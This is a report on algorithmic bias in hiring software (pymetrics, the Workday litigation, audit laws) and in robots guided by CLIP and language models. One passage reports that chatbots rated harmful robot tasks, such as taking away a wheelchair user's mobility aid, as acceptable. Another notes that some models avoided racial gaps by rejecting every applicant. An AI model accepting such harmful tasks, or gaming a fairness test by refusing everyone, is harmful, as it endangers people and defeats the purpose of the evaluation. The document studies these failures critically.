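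The four suitable candidates in the experiment were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice, and it was a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment shows that people don't cancel out a bias among similar candidates, but not that they would accept a clearly worse candidate because a computer recommended him. Most participants also weren't professional recruiters, and a recruiter with more time might examine the candidates more carefully. Still, recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates, and a small bias has the most influence on those choices.

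The result also supports Steve Rolston's objection to GRADE, that a reviewer who has seen a low score will read the file differently. It makes Amazon's assurance less comforting too, because recruiters who only looked at the tool's recommendations could have absorbed some of its bias.

A possible remedy is to have reviewers think about their own biases before they screen résumés. The University of Washington reported that bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link ideas such as race and status. The evidence is weak because, although the order of the tasks made a difference overall, none of the paper's comparisons between individual conditions was statistically significant.

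Reviewers also can't easily spot bias in a single shortlist. If the AI recommends two White men out of four good candidates, the choice may be fair, and a bias would show only when someone counts the recommendations across many jobs. An employer that relies on human review therefore needs to test how well it works. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing reviewers who work alone, reviewers who see the AI's prediction, and reviewers who also see the evidence behind it, and checking whether they defer to the AI more for some groups of candidates than others.

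## One screening vendor for many employers: pymetrics and Workday

A single employer rarely has enough data to count recommendations across many jobs, but a company that sells screening software to many employers may. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics, one such vendor, scored between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, mostly large companies. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential company information from the paper but could not veto its findings.

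When many employers depend on one vendor, a flaw in its method can harm the same group of people at all of them. It can also leave an individual with few other places to apply. The researchers looked for both effects.

### How pymetrics scored applicants

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that pymetrics intended to measure traits such as planning, altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. Twelve of the games were the same for every job. If someone applied within 330 days for another job that used pymetrics, the company reused their earlier results.

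The employer chose at least 50 people who already worked in the role as the good examples for training, and pymetrics took random profiles from its database as the other examples. The trained model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58.2% of applicants. A typical position attracted about 2,400 applications, so a manager was unlikely to look at anyone in the other 41.8%. Some employers divided the scores into three or five bands instead of using a single cutoff.

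A model trained this way learns whatever distinguishes current employees from other people, whether or not it matters for the job. Suppose 60% of people in group A and 40% in group B play a certain game quickly. The groups are equally common in the database, so 50% of the random profiles are quick. If 40 of the 50 employees come from group A, the share of quick players among them should be about:

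(0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 56%

Speed now looks like a sign of a suitable employee, even if it has no bearing on the work, and a model that gives higher scores for it will favour group A. Speed has become a weak proxy for race, even though the games include no questions about race.

pymetrics knew of this danger and tried to debias every model before an employer used it. In an earlier study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The company's own researchers later reported that its recommendations, taken together, showed no gap between groups large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

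### Pooled results and results by job

Bommasani and colleagues found much the same when they pooled all the positions:

| Group | Recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

Every ratio is well above 0.8. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately, and a vendor's overall average can hide large gaps in individual jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance.

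Imagine two jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Both together | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

The first job falls below the four-fifths threshold for Black applicants and the second falls below it for white applicants, but the pooled selection rates are equal. The second employer's preference for Black applicants does not help a Black applicant who wants the first job.

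Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the screening tool recommends 80% of applicants in each racial group for one job and 40% for another. If 80 of 100 white applicants choose the first job and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose the second, the tool recommends 72 white applicants and 48 Black applicants. The pooled ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 0.67, although the rates are equal within each job. Calculating the ratio separately for each job avoids both errors.

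It does leave fewer people in each count, so chance has more influence. For that reason the researchers counted a ratio below 0.8 as adverse impact only if it also passed a significance test, which compares the gap in selection rates with the gap that chance could plausibly produce:

z = (higher rate − lower rate) / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. The result is significant if z is at least 1.96. If the two groups really had the same chance of a recommendation, a gap that large in either direction would appear only about 5% of the time. For the first imaginary job, p is 0.6, so:

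z = (0.7 − 0.5) / √[0.6 × 0.4 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 2.9

That passes. With only 30 applicants in each group, the same rates give a z of 1.6, which doesn't.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some statistically significant results by chance. To account for this, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and requires more evidence than a single test would. It is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results accepted as significant.

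After this correction, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 136 (17.6%) without it. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.3%) showed adverse impact after correction. Only six positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants, and only four on white applicants.

The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Part of the difference between 10.6% and 25.9% may come from the statistical test, because a gap is easier to detect in a position with thousands of applicants than in one with dozens.

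The gaps in these positions were wide. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most favoured racial group in each position, they would have made 11,513 more recommendations among 39,986 applications:

11,513 / 39,986 = 29%

Black applicants' recommendation rate in these positions was therefore 29 percentage points lower on average. For Asian applicants, the same calculation gives 29,320 missing recommendations among 115,317 applications, a gap of 25 points. The true gaps are probably slightly smaller, because the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best, and sometimes that group did best partly by luck.

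Even grouping the jobs by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Black applicants for computing and mathematical jobs had a combined ratio of 0.81, just above the threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact on them.

Differences between men and women were much smaller. Only 17 positions, under 2%, showed adverse impact on women. But when race and sex are considered together, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Some of that increase comes from the method, because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the top group's rate, which lowers every other group's ratio.

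Bommasani and colleagues don't establish why the vendor's debiasing fell short. Pymetrics may have balanced its models on people whose game results differed from later applicants' results. A model that treats groups equally in one set of people can still favour one group in another set.

### How far the race findings reach

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers had no names to infer it from. They think the missing data led them to undercount adverse impact, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. They probably did undercount the affected positions and applications. The effect on the size of the gaps is less certain, since applicants who report their race may do better or worse than those who don't.

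A low ratio also doesn't show that a model was unlawful. The researchers applied an American standard to applicants worldwide, only 16% of whom gave the United States as their country, while more than half gave none. They had no data on how anyone performed at work, so they couldn't test whether the scores predicted this or whether a less unequal model would have served employers as well. An employer might be able to justify a low ratio, but finding out would require examining each of the 82 positions.

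It is equally hard to tell whether the software was worse than the people it replaced. In the 108-firm experiment that Gao and colleagues imitated, Kline, Rose and Walters estimated that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for 7% of positions. The pymetrics figure of 10.6% is higher, but the two aren't directly comparable. Kline and his colleagues sent résumés of equal quality and looked for an effect of the name, whereas the pymetrics figure comes from comparing outcomes for real applicants, who may have differed in relevant ways.

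The data end in 2022, and pymetrics used games, while many employers now use language models to read résumés. The percentages shouldn't be applied to those tools. But the case for counting each position separately doesn't depend on the technology, because an overall average could hide the same gaps at any vendor with many clients.

### Rejection by every employer

Someone whom one employer rejects can normally hope that the next will judge differently. To test how far this held for pymetrics applicants, the researchers calculated how many people would get no recommendation at all if each position's decision were independent of the others. For one applicant, this is the product of the positions' rejection rates. If three positions reject 40%, 50% and 30% of their applicants, the chance of failing at all three is:

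0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6%

The share of people rejected from every position they applied to was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would produce roughly 3% (0.418⁴). Among those who applied to ten, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation.

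The ten-application figure is striking but rests on only 522 people, about 21 of whom failed every time. The four-application figure covers 35,712 people, so it is much stronger evidence that the decisions were linked.

Different employers shared 42 of the models, so a person who applied to two employers with the same model could get exactly the same score twice, but few people applied to such a pair. More often, employers used separate models that gave similar weights to the same stored game results. A person who played badly because of a headache would have those results used in every pymetrics application for the next 330 days.

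The researchers contrast this with Kline and colleagues' experiment, where applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as they would be if employers decided independently. For instance, 1.5% of the fictitious applicants who had applied to 16 jobs received no reply from any employer, against a predicted 1.2%. The researchers suggest that the extra rejections in their own data may be a distinctive result of relying on one vendor.

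That comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and his colleagues deliberately made their résumés equally appealing, so no applicant was much stronger than another. Real applicants do differ, and such differences can produce repeated rejection without any shared software. Suppose half of applicants are strong, with a 20% chance of rejection each time, and half are weak, with a 64% chance. The average is 42%, close to the pymetrics figure. If four employers judge everyone separately, the share rejected by all four is:

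(0.5 × 0.2⁴) + (0.5 × 0.64⁴) = 8.5%

This is nearly the 10% the researchers observed, and far above the 3% they would count as independent. So rejections clustered on the same people, but the data don't show how much of this came from the shared vendor. To separate the two causes, researchers would need several vendors to score the same real applicants. If different vendors kept rejecting the same people, the applicants' qualities would be the more likely cause, although two vendors can share training data and mistakes.

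The researchers could at least check whether any applicant would get no recommendations at all, because a model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same game results. They asked pymetrics to run the game results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its other models, and got results for 939 people and 495 models. Every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 models, or about 11%.

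Applying to 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers also ran the analysis with only the models that each person had faced or that shared at least one applicant with those models. To bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, a person would need to apply to jobs screened by 25 of these models, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A recommendation would only get the application in front of a human recruiter. In practice, 84% of the people in the data applied to just one pymetrics-screened position, though they may have applied elsewhere too.

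### Mobley v. Workday: the allegations

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 without any data from a vendor. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), a July 2024 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises Mobley's account. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 and got none of them, although he met the requirements. One was at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, where he already held a contract role with matching qualifications. Another employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His résumé listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so it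 gave clues to both his race and his age.

The rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer made the decision, but it doesn't show why. A long run of rejections is also weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. An applicant with a 3% chance of success each time has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of failing 100 times in a row. Many people apply for large numbers of jobs, so some of them will be rejected that many times even without bias.

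Mobley also alleged that Workday's tools incorporated pymetrics. The pymetrics study is not evidence against Workday, because the researchers did not examine Workday's software and the three features now in dispute are different ones.

Workday denies the claims. After a ruling in June 2026, it said that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. If true, this would rule out a direct penalty like the one at St George's, but outcomes could still be unequal, since pymetrics' models had no field for race either.

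### What the court has decided

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far concern which claims can go ahead, who can join them and what evidence the plaintiffs can see. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim.

The first dispute was whether discrimination law covers a software vendor. Federal law applies to employers, their agents and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 because it did not support treating Workday as any of these, but she let Mobley revise it. In April the EEOC backed him in a brief, arguing that Workday could be an employment agency, an agent or an "indirect employer", according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

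In July 2024 Lin accepted the agent theory because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday's software part of their traditional job of deciding whom to reject and whom to interview. She distinguished this software from software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way". She rejected the employment-agency theory because Mobley had not shown that Workday found candidates for employers, as employment agencies do.

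Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who used it didn't know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law didn't cover the vendor, it seemed nobody would be liable. This is a persuasive reason for covering vendors, since they are often the only ones who know how a model works.

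The same order dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, but it allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* explains that Lin relied on the number and timing of the rejections and the allegation that the tools learned from biased data.

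On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. Mobley only had to make a plausible case that the applicants had faced a common policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called this a "low bar". In July 2025 Lin extended the group to people screened with tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. More than 15,000 people have joined.

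Three other applicants have since joined Mobley as named plaintiffs and added claims under California law, including one for sex discrimination. On 22 June 2026 Lin let the California claims proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin held that the state's law can apply to conduct there even if the applicant lives elsewhere. She also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customer was. Under California law, an agent can be directly liable for its own part in hiring.

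The ruling also allowed a disability claim by a plaintiff who, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, has asthma and has survived cancer. She alleges that hiring software can infer poor health from employment gaps or medical leave, even without direct information about an illness. Workday objected that she lacked permission to add this theory, but did not dispute its plausibility in that motion. Lin removed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans and a claim based on Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

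In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday may still be able to challenge that ruling in a later appeal.

### Evidence the plaintiffs cannot get

The plaintiffs need outcome data for each group, like the data Bommasani and colleagues had, to establish adverse impact. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused two requests that might have provided it. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes her reasons.

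The first request was for Workday's own bias tests. Beeler ruled that these were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday publicly advertises its bias testing, but she held that mentioning the tests did not waive the protection. The second request was for applicants' data from the employers, some of whom had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Beeler found that Workday had no right to demand this data from its customers.

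She did order Workday to hand over demographic reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire. The reports may show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but they are a poor substitute for selection rates among its customers' applicants.

The ruling on bias tests may, unfortunately, encourage companies to keep their results secret. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm represents employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their testing so that it stays confidential. Companies have good reason to seek frank legal advice, but a company that does this can tell the public that it tests for bias without showing anyone the results.

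### Workday's filings of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings. In one, Workday opposes class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it says could cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. In the other, it asks Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people bringing age claims. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

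Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age-discrimination group. It also says two companies built the three disputed features from different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new opening.

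This is a serious objection to treating all the applicants as one group. The pymetrics results partly support it. Most positions did not show adverse impact on Black applicants, even though pymetrics had built every model, so a fault in one job does not prove a fault in another. But the same results show why the plaintiffs need data for each job, and why an overall average from Workday would not settle the case in its favour.

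Workday also argues from the plaintiffs' own statements. The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If the AI were to blame, one might expect applicants to do worse at the 112. But most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence, so the plaintiffs could report the same outcomes from both sets of employers even if the AI had halved one group's chances. A proper test would compare each group's selection rates at the two sets of employers, after allowing for differences between the jobs.

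The company also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, but the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes. These gaps weaken the plaintiffs' case, because the plaintiffs have the burden of proof, but they are not evidence that older applicants did as well as younger ones.

### Laws on hiring algorithms

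The Workday case depends on discrimination laws that Congress passed decades before employers used AI. Newer laws add audits, set duties for companies that build hiring tools, or close off a defence:

| Law | Whom it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| US federal discrimination law | Employers and, under the 2024 Workday ruling, vendors acting as their agents | Lets applicants sue over unjustified unequal outcomes |
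| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools in the city | Requires a yearly bias audit by sex and by race or ethnicity |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Employers | Stops them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use hiring AI in the EU | Classes hiring AI as "high-risk" and sets duties for both |

**Federal enforcement** has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, through Executive Order 14281, to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Private cases such as Mobley's can continue, but an applicant who sues without an agency's help has to find the money, the lawyers and the data. Mobley's lawyers have already struggled with these demands. In January 2026, a week before a deadline, they asked for six more months, and Lin said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep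 at the wheel".

New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day under Local Law 144. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state comptroller's audit found weaknesses in enforcement in December 2025. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their software, so an employer without a published bias audit hasn't necessarily broken the law.

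The pymetrics study shows another gap in the city's rules. A vendor may give an auditor data from several employers, and the official example appears to combine it all into one set of ratios. An audit of pymetrics done this way could have reported the ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed all 82 affected positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position. This would take little extra work because the vendor already has to collect the data, although positions with few applicants would still need to be combined. The city's audit also leaves out age and disability, so it could not have tested two of Mobley's three original claims.

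Under Connecticut's law, which took effect on 1 October 2026, an employer cannot answer a discrimination claim by blaming the software. Mills calls this the strictest rule on employer liability in any US state. It gives employers a reason to question vendors before they buy, but applicants still have to show that discrimination took place, and the law alone does not give them the evidence.

The EU AI Act puts duties, including risk management and human oversight, on both the company that supplies a hiring system and the employer that uses it. This avoids some of the argument over whether a vendor is an employer's agent. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that date may have changed, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

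None of these laws deals directly with rejection by every employer. An applicant the software repeatedly rejects for slow reactions may have no claim unless the pattern follows race, age or another protected characteristic. US regulators would also struggle to notice these repeated rejections, because the workforce reports that employers send to the EEOC give company totals and don't track individual applicants across companies.

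Vendors do hold such records but have little reason to share them. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will make other companies less willing to share records as pymetrics did. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for independent researchers, as the EU already does for the largest online platforms.

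## Robots that act on stereotypes

A robot can act on its own output, whereas an employer decides what to do with a score or recommendation from hiring software. In *The Ugly Truth About Ourselves and Our Robot Creations*, Howard and Borenstein (2017) argued that robots would inherit the biases already found in face recognition, speech recognition and search engines because they would depend on the same kinds of software.

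Howard and Borenstein's examples were future robots. A police robot in a busy street could not watch everyone equally closely, so its designers would need a way to choose whom to watch, and they might copy the profiling that human officers use. A medical robot might have to decide whether to help a child or an older adult first. Howard and Borenstein had no experiments to support these predictions, but they did propose a counterfactual test like Collier's, in which an investigator would change the race entered for a person.

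A biased output can be more dangerous when a robot acts on it. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) points out that a robot can cause irreversible injuries, and that no person checks a fully autonomous robot's choice before it moves. People who meet a robot in a public place usually haven't chosen to deal with it. The danger also depends on the robot's job, since many robot actions, such as putting the wrong item in a box, are harmless and easy to reverse.

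### From a command to a movement

Hundt and colleagues tested CLIPort, a published system that controls a robot arm at a table. It works roughly like this:

1. A person types a command, such as "pack the yellow block in the brown box".
2. A model called CLIP turns the words into an embedding (a list of numbers).
3. A second network combines these numbers with a picture of the table from above, and predicts the best place to grasp and the best place to let go.
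4. The arm picks up whatever is at the first place and releases it at the second.

CLIPort's developers trained the second network on ten table-top tasks, which would not have taught it what a criminal or a homemaker looks like. Those associations came from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions collected from the internet. CLIP gives similar numbers to a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog". If captions use "doctor" mostly for men, the numbers for "doctor" end up closer to those for pictures of men. CLIPort's developers added CLIP to their robot unchanged, including the bias it had learned from its training data.

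The last step, choosing the highest score, can exaggerate a slight bias. If "doctor" matches the face on one block with a score of 0.26 and the face on another with 0.25, the system will pick up the first block every time.

OpenAI had warned in its documentation for CLIP that every deployed use was out of scope, because the model's performance varied so much with the categories people asked it to recognise. Several robotics teams used CLIP anyway. Hundt and colleagues found that only CLIPort's paper mentioned unchecked bias, in an appendix.

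### The experiment with faces on blocks

Hundt and colleagues ran CLIPort in a simulator with a robot arm, a box and two blocks. Each block had a passport-style photograph of one person on every side. The 597 photographs came from a research collection whose subjects had reported their own race and sex, and everyone pictured wore the same grey shirt. The two people shown together always differed in race, sex or both.

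The researchers gave the robot 62 commands of the form "pack the … block in the brown box". The missing word might be "person", "doctor", "criminal", "homemaker", a colour, a religion or a slur. In each of the 1.3 million trials, the robot could make up to three moves, so it could pack one block, both or neither.

Across all the commands, the robot packed blocks with men's faces about 49% of the time and those with women's faces about 42%. It packed Black women's blocks least often, at 37.5%, and Asian men's most often, at 49.1%. Of the 28 pairs of groups, 27 showed a statistically significant difference, though with so many trials even a gap of half a percentage point can be significant. The trials also reused the same photographs, as few as 52 for some groups, so the smallest gaps may partly reflect which people were in the collection.

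Hundt and colleagues describe a racial hierarchy with White people at the top, followed by Asian, Latino and Black people. The evidence is stronger for the bottom of that order than for the top. The robot packed White women's blocks about 1 percentage point more often than Asian women's, but White men's about half a percentage point less often than Asian men's.

To look for particular stereotypes, the researchers divided each group's rate by the rate for White men given the same command. White men therefore always score 100:

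| Face on the block | "block" | "person block" | "criminal block" | "doctor block" | "homemaker block" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 97 | 88 | 106 | 94 | 99 |
| Black woman | 80 | 69 | 81 | 78 | 100 |
| Latina woman | 87 | 73 | 81 | 80 | 97 |
| White woman | 96 | 79 | 89 | 84 | 92 |
| Asian woman | 92 | 76 | 103 | 83 | 93 |

The "criminal" result is the most disturbing but also one of the least certain. The figure for Black men rises from 88 for "person" to 106 for "criminal", with a margin of error of about 18, and the researchers' table doesn't mark it as significant. The figure for Asian women rises even more. Every figure is relative to White men, so if the robot packed White men's blocks as "criminal" less often, everyone else's figures would rise.

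The "doctor" result depends on which command it is compared with. White and Asian women did significantly worse for "doctor block" than for plain "block", which suggests a stereotype about doctors. But all four groups of women did worse still for "person block". The robot may instead have been less likely to pick women whenever a command described a human being, which would be a serious bias but not a stereotype about doctors.

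The evidence for a specific stereotype is strongest for "homemaker". The figure for Black women rises from 80 for a plain block to 100, and the figure for Latina women rises from 87 to 97. Both changes are significant. The figure for White women doesn't rise, so a general link between women and housework can't explain the result.

### Commands that a photograph can't answer

Hundt and colleagues object to the robot choosing at all. Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a criminal, and physiognomy, the pseudoscience based on the idea that they could, has been discredited. The photographs also had no white coat or name badge to identify a doctor. In their view, evening out the choices would not be enough, because a robot that labelled Black and White men criminals equally often would still be doing so without evidence.

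The researchers suggest that a well-designed system might stop and refuse such a command, although they call the correct behaviour an open question. By their measure, CLIPort "successfully refused" in 33% of trials, and a robot with its emergency stop pressed would refuse in 100%. The argument is convincing for words like "criminal", but the measure is crude. CLIPort had no way to decline a command, so the 33% presumably counts trials in which it failed to pack anything. The average also includes the command "pack the block in the brown box", which the researchers agree requires no judgement about a person.

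A better test would include commands the robot should obey as well as ones it should refuse. Otherwise, a robot could pass by never moving, just as some language models avoided racial gaps in admissions by rejecting everybody. *FairLens* (2026), a set of tests for models that take in pictures and text, builds on this distinction. It draws on an earlier benchmark that separated questions with enough evidence from ambiguous ones, and the correct response is to abstain when the evidence is insufficient.

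The experiment was artificial in other ways too. The researchers tested only one system, in simulation, and few people will ever ask a robot to pack a "criminal block". The researchers reply that engineers normally test robots in simulation and fix any faults before building anything. That is a good reason not to deploy CLIPort around people, but the experiment doesn't show how often a working robot would face such a choice or what harm would follow.

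Robots could act on stereotypes in ordinary tasks. CLIPort's own test objects included household products with faces on the packaging. Hundt and colleagues suggest that if a warehouse robot handled boxes showing Black women less reliably, the warehouse might need people to pack them and charge more for it. They also suggest that a child who asks a toy robot for the doctor doll might keep getting the White one. They didn't measure either effect.

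### Robots directed by language models

CLIP only helped CLIPort find objects. Later systems also use a language model to decide what the robot should do. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested such models with written prompts, without a robot.

For the discrimination tests they used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model. They followed an existing robotics method in which the model calculates how probable each available action is as a continuation of the prompt, and the robot takes the likeliest:

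chosen action = the option with the highest p(option | prompt)

In one prompt, the researchers wrote that the robot could stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away, and then described the person. They swapped in dozens of descriptions covering gender, race, nationality, religion, disability and age. This was close to the test Howard and Borenstein had proposed.

- **Trust:** GPT-3.5 gave low trust to people described as blind, mute, paralysed or "gypsy" when choosing partners for factory work.
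- **Security:** Mistral gave Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people at least a 70% probability of being high-risk.
- **Facial expression:** Mistral chose disgust as the robot's expression on seeing an Iraqi, Christian, Muslim or Jewish person. GPT-3.5 chose sadness for blind and paralysed people.
- **Chores:** GPT-3.5 preferred to ask women to do laundry, by 42 percentage points, and men to carry a heavy box, by 32. It preferred a non-disabled person to cook dinner by 67 points, almost regardless of what the disability was.

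GPT-3.5's answers changed with the word used for a group. It predicted that a "gypsy" person's room would be dirty but not a Romani person's, although both words refer to the same people. In a hotel, it favored helping a White guest over an African American one, but a Black guest over a White one. A developer who tested only one term for each group could easily miss the bias or get its direction wrong.

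Mistral's results were spread more evenly across groups, but that may not mean it was fairer. It also favored asking someone other than an "adult" to carry the heavy box, by 46 points on average, even though the alternatives included a child and an elderly person. The researchers raise the possibility that some of the evenness came from a poor understanding of the task.

Both models tended to give White people, able-bodied people and cisgender men low priority for rescue. Azeem and colleagues regard this as mostly positive, since disasters tend to hit disadvantaged groups harder. But it is hard to accept as a rule for a rescue robot, which should respond to injuries and danger. Race is at best a weak proxy for either.

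These tests show which answers the models favored when they had to choose. The prompts stated each person's identity and often offered only three answers, with no option to decline. A real robot might never be given this information, but it could learn it from conversation or guess it from a camera image, and some researchers design robots to adapt to a user's nationality or gender. The simplest protection is to keep those details out of the prompt unless the task needs them.

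A second set of tests covered harmful instructions. The researchers asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate tasks for a robot, 31 of them harmful:

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |

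The first column is the most worrying. All four chatbots accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid, which could leave a wheelchair user stranded. They were better at rejecting a crime when the instruction named it than when it only described the steps, such as collecting people's credit cards. The second column is weaker evidence because the chatbots only had to say how difficult each task was, and a chatbot can correctly say that a theft is feasible without agreeing to commit it.

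The researchers count a model as unsafe if it fails even once, as engineers would ground an aircraft after one critical fault. That rule is sensible for machines that work near people, but it means the verdict "all models failed" covers both Copilot's single acceptance and HuggingChat's ten.

King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), published when the study came out in a journal, described robots that run on popular models as "currently unsafe" for general use. The models in the study's 2024 version were already old by then, so the counts from that version are poor evidence about robots built in 2026.

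Newer tests show that the underlying problem persists, although they examine models, not robots. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the face, not the background or clothing, in realistic pictures of people in six occupations. Five leading models still treated demographic groups differently when asked to choose between two people, guess someone's social position or recommend a salary. The gaps varied a lot between these tasks, so a result about salaries may not apply to a robot that fetches and carries objects.

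### Bodies, voices and jobs

A robot's design can also carry bias. Designers choose its colour, shape, voice and job, and Seaborn (2024) argues in *Bots against Bias* that they build their biases into humanlike robots whether they know it or not. This is the clearest case of bias entering through design, because it needs no training data.

In an interview with The Robot Report, Howard worried that giving assistants female voices by default could reinforce an expectation that women should be subservient. She also asked why Pepper, a humanoid service robot made by SoftBank, had a curvy body. Her concern is plausible, but people would have to apply ideas about women to the machine and then treat actual women differently as a result.

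Azeem and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies, which found that people see robots as male by default and apply human gender stereotypes to them. Most people may therefore treat a robot as male even if its designer gives it no gender. The review also found that men tend to engage with robots more than women do.

People also respond to a robot's apparent race. *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (2018) compared public YouTube comments on videos of three humanlike robots, Bina48, Nadine and Yangyang. Commenters dehumanised the robots made to look Black or Asian more than the one made to look White. The comments were spontaneous, which is an advantage over a laboratory questionnaire. But the robots presumably differed in more than race, and people who comment on YouTube aren't a representative sample. The study is therefore better evidence that racist reactions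 to robots occur than of how much a robot's colour contributes to them.

*From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (2025) links people's choice of robot to the job it would do and to racial cues they have just seen. If customers prefer certain colours of robot for certain jobs, a manufacturer that makes what sells could reproduce a stereotype even if nobody in the company holds it.

### Pedestrians that detectors miss

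Howard and Borenstein worried about how a self-driving car would choose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. A more basic requirement is that the car can detect everyone.

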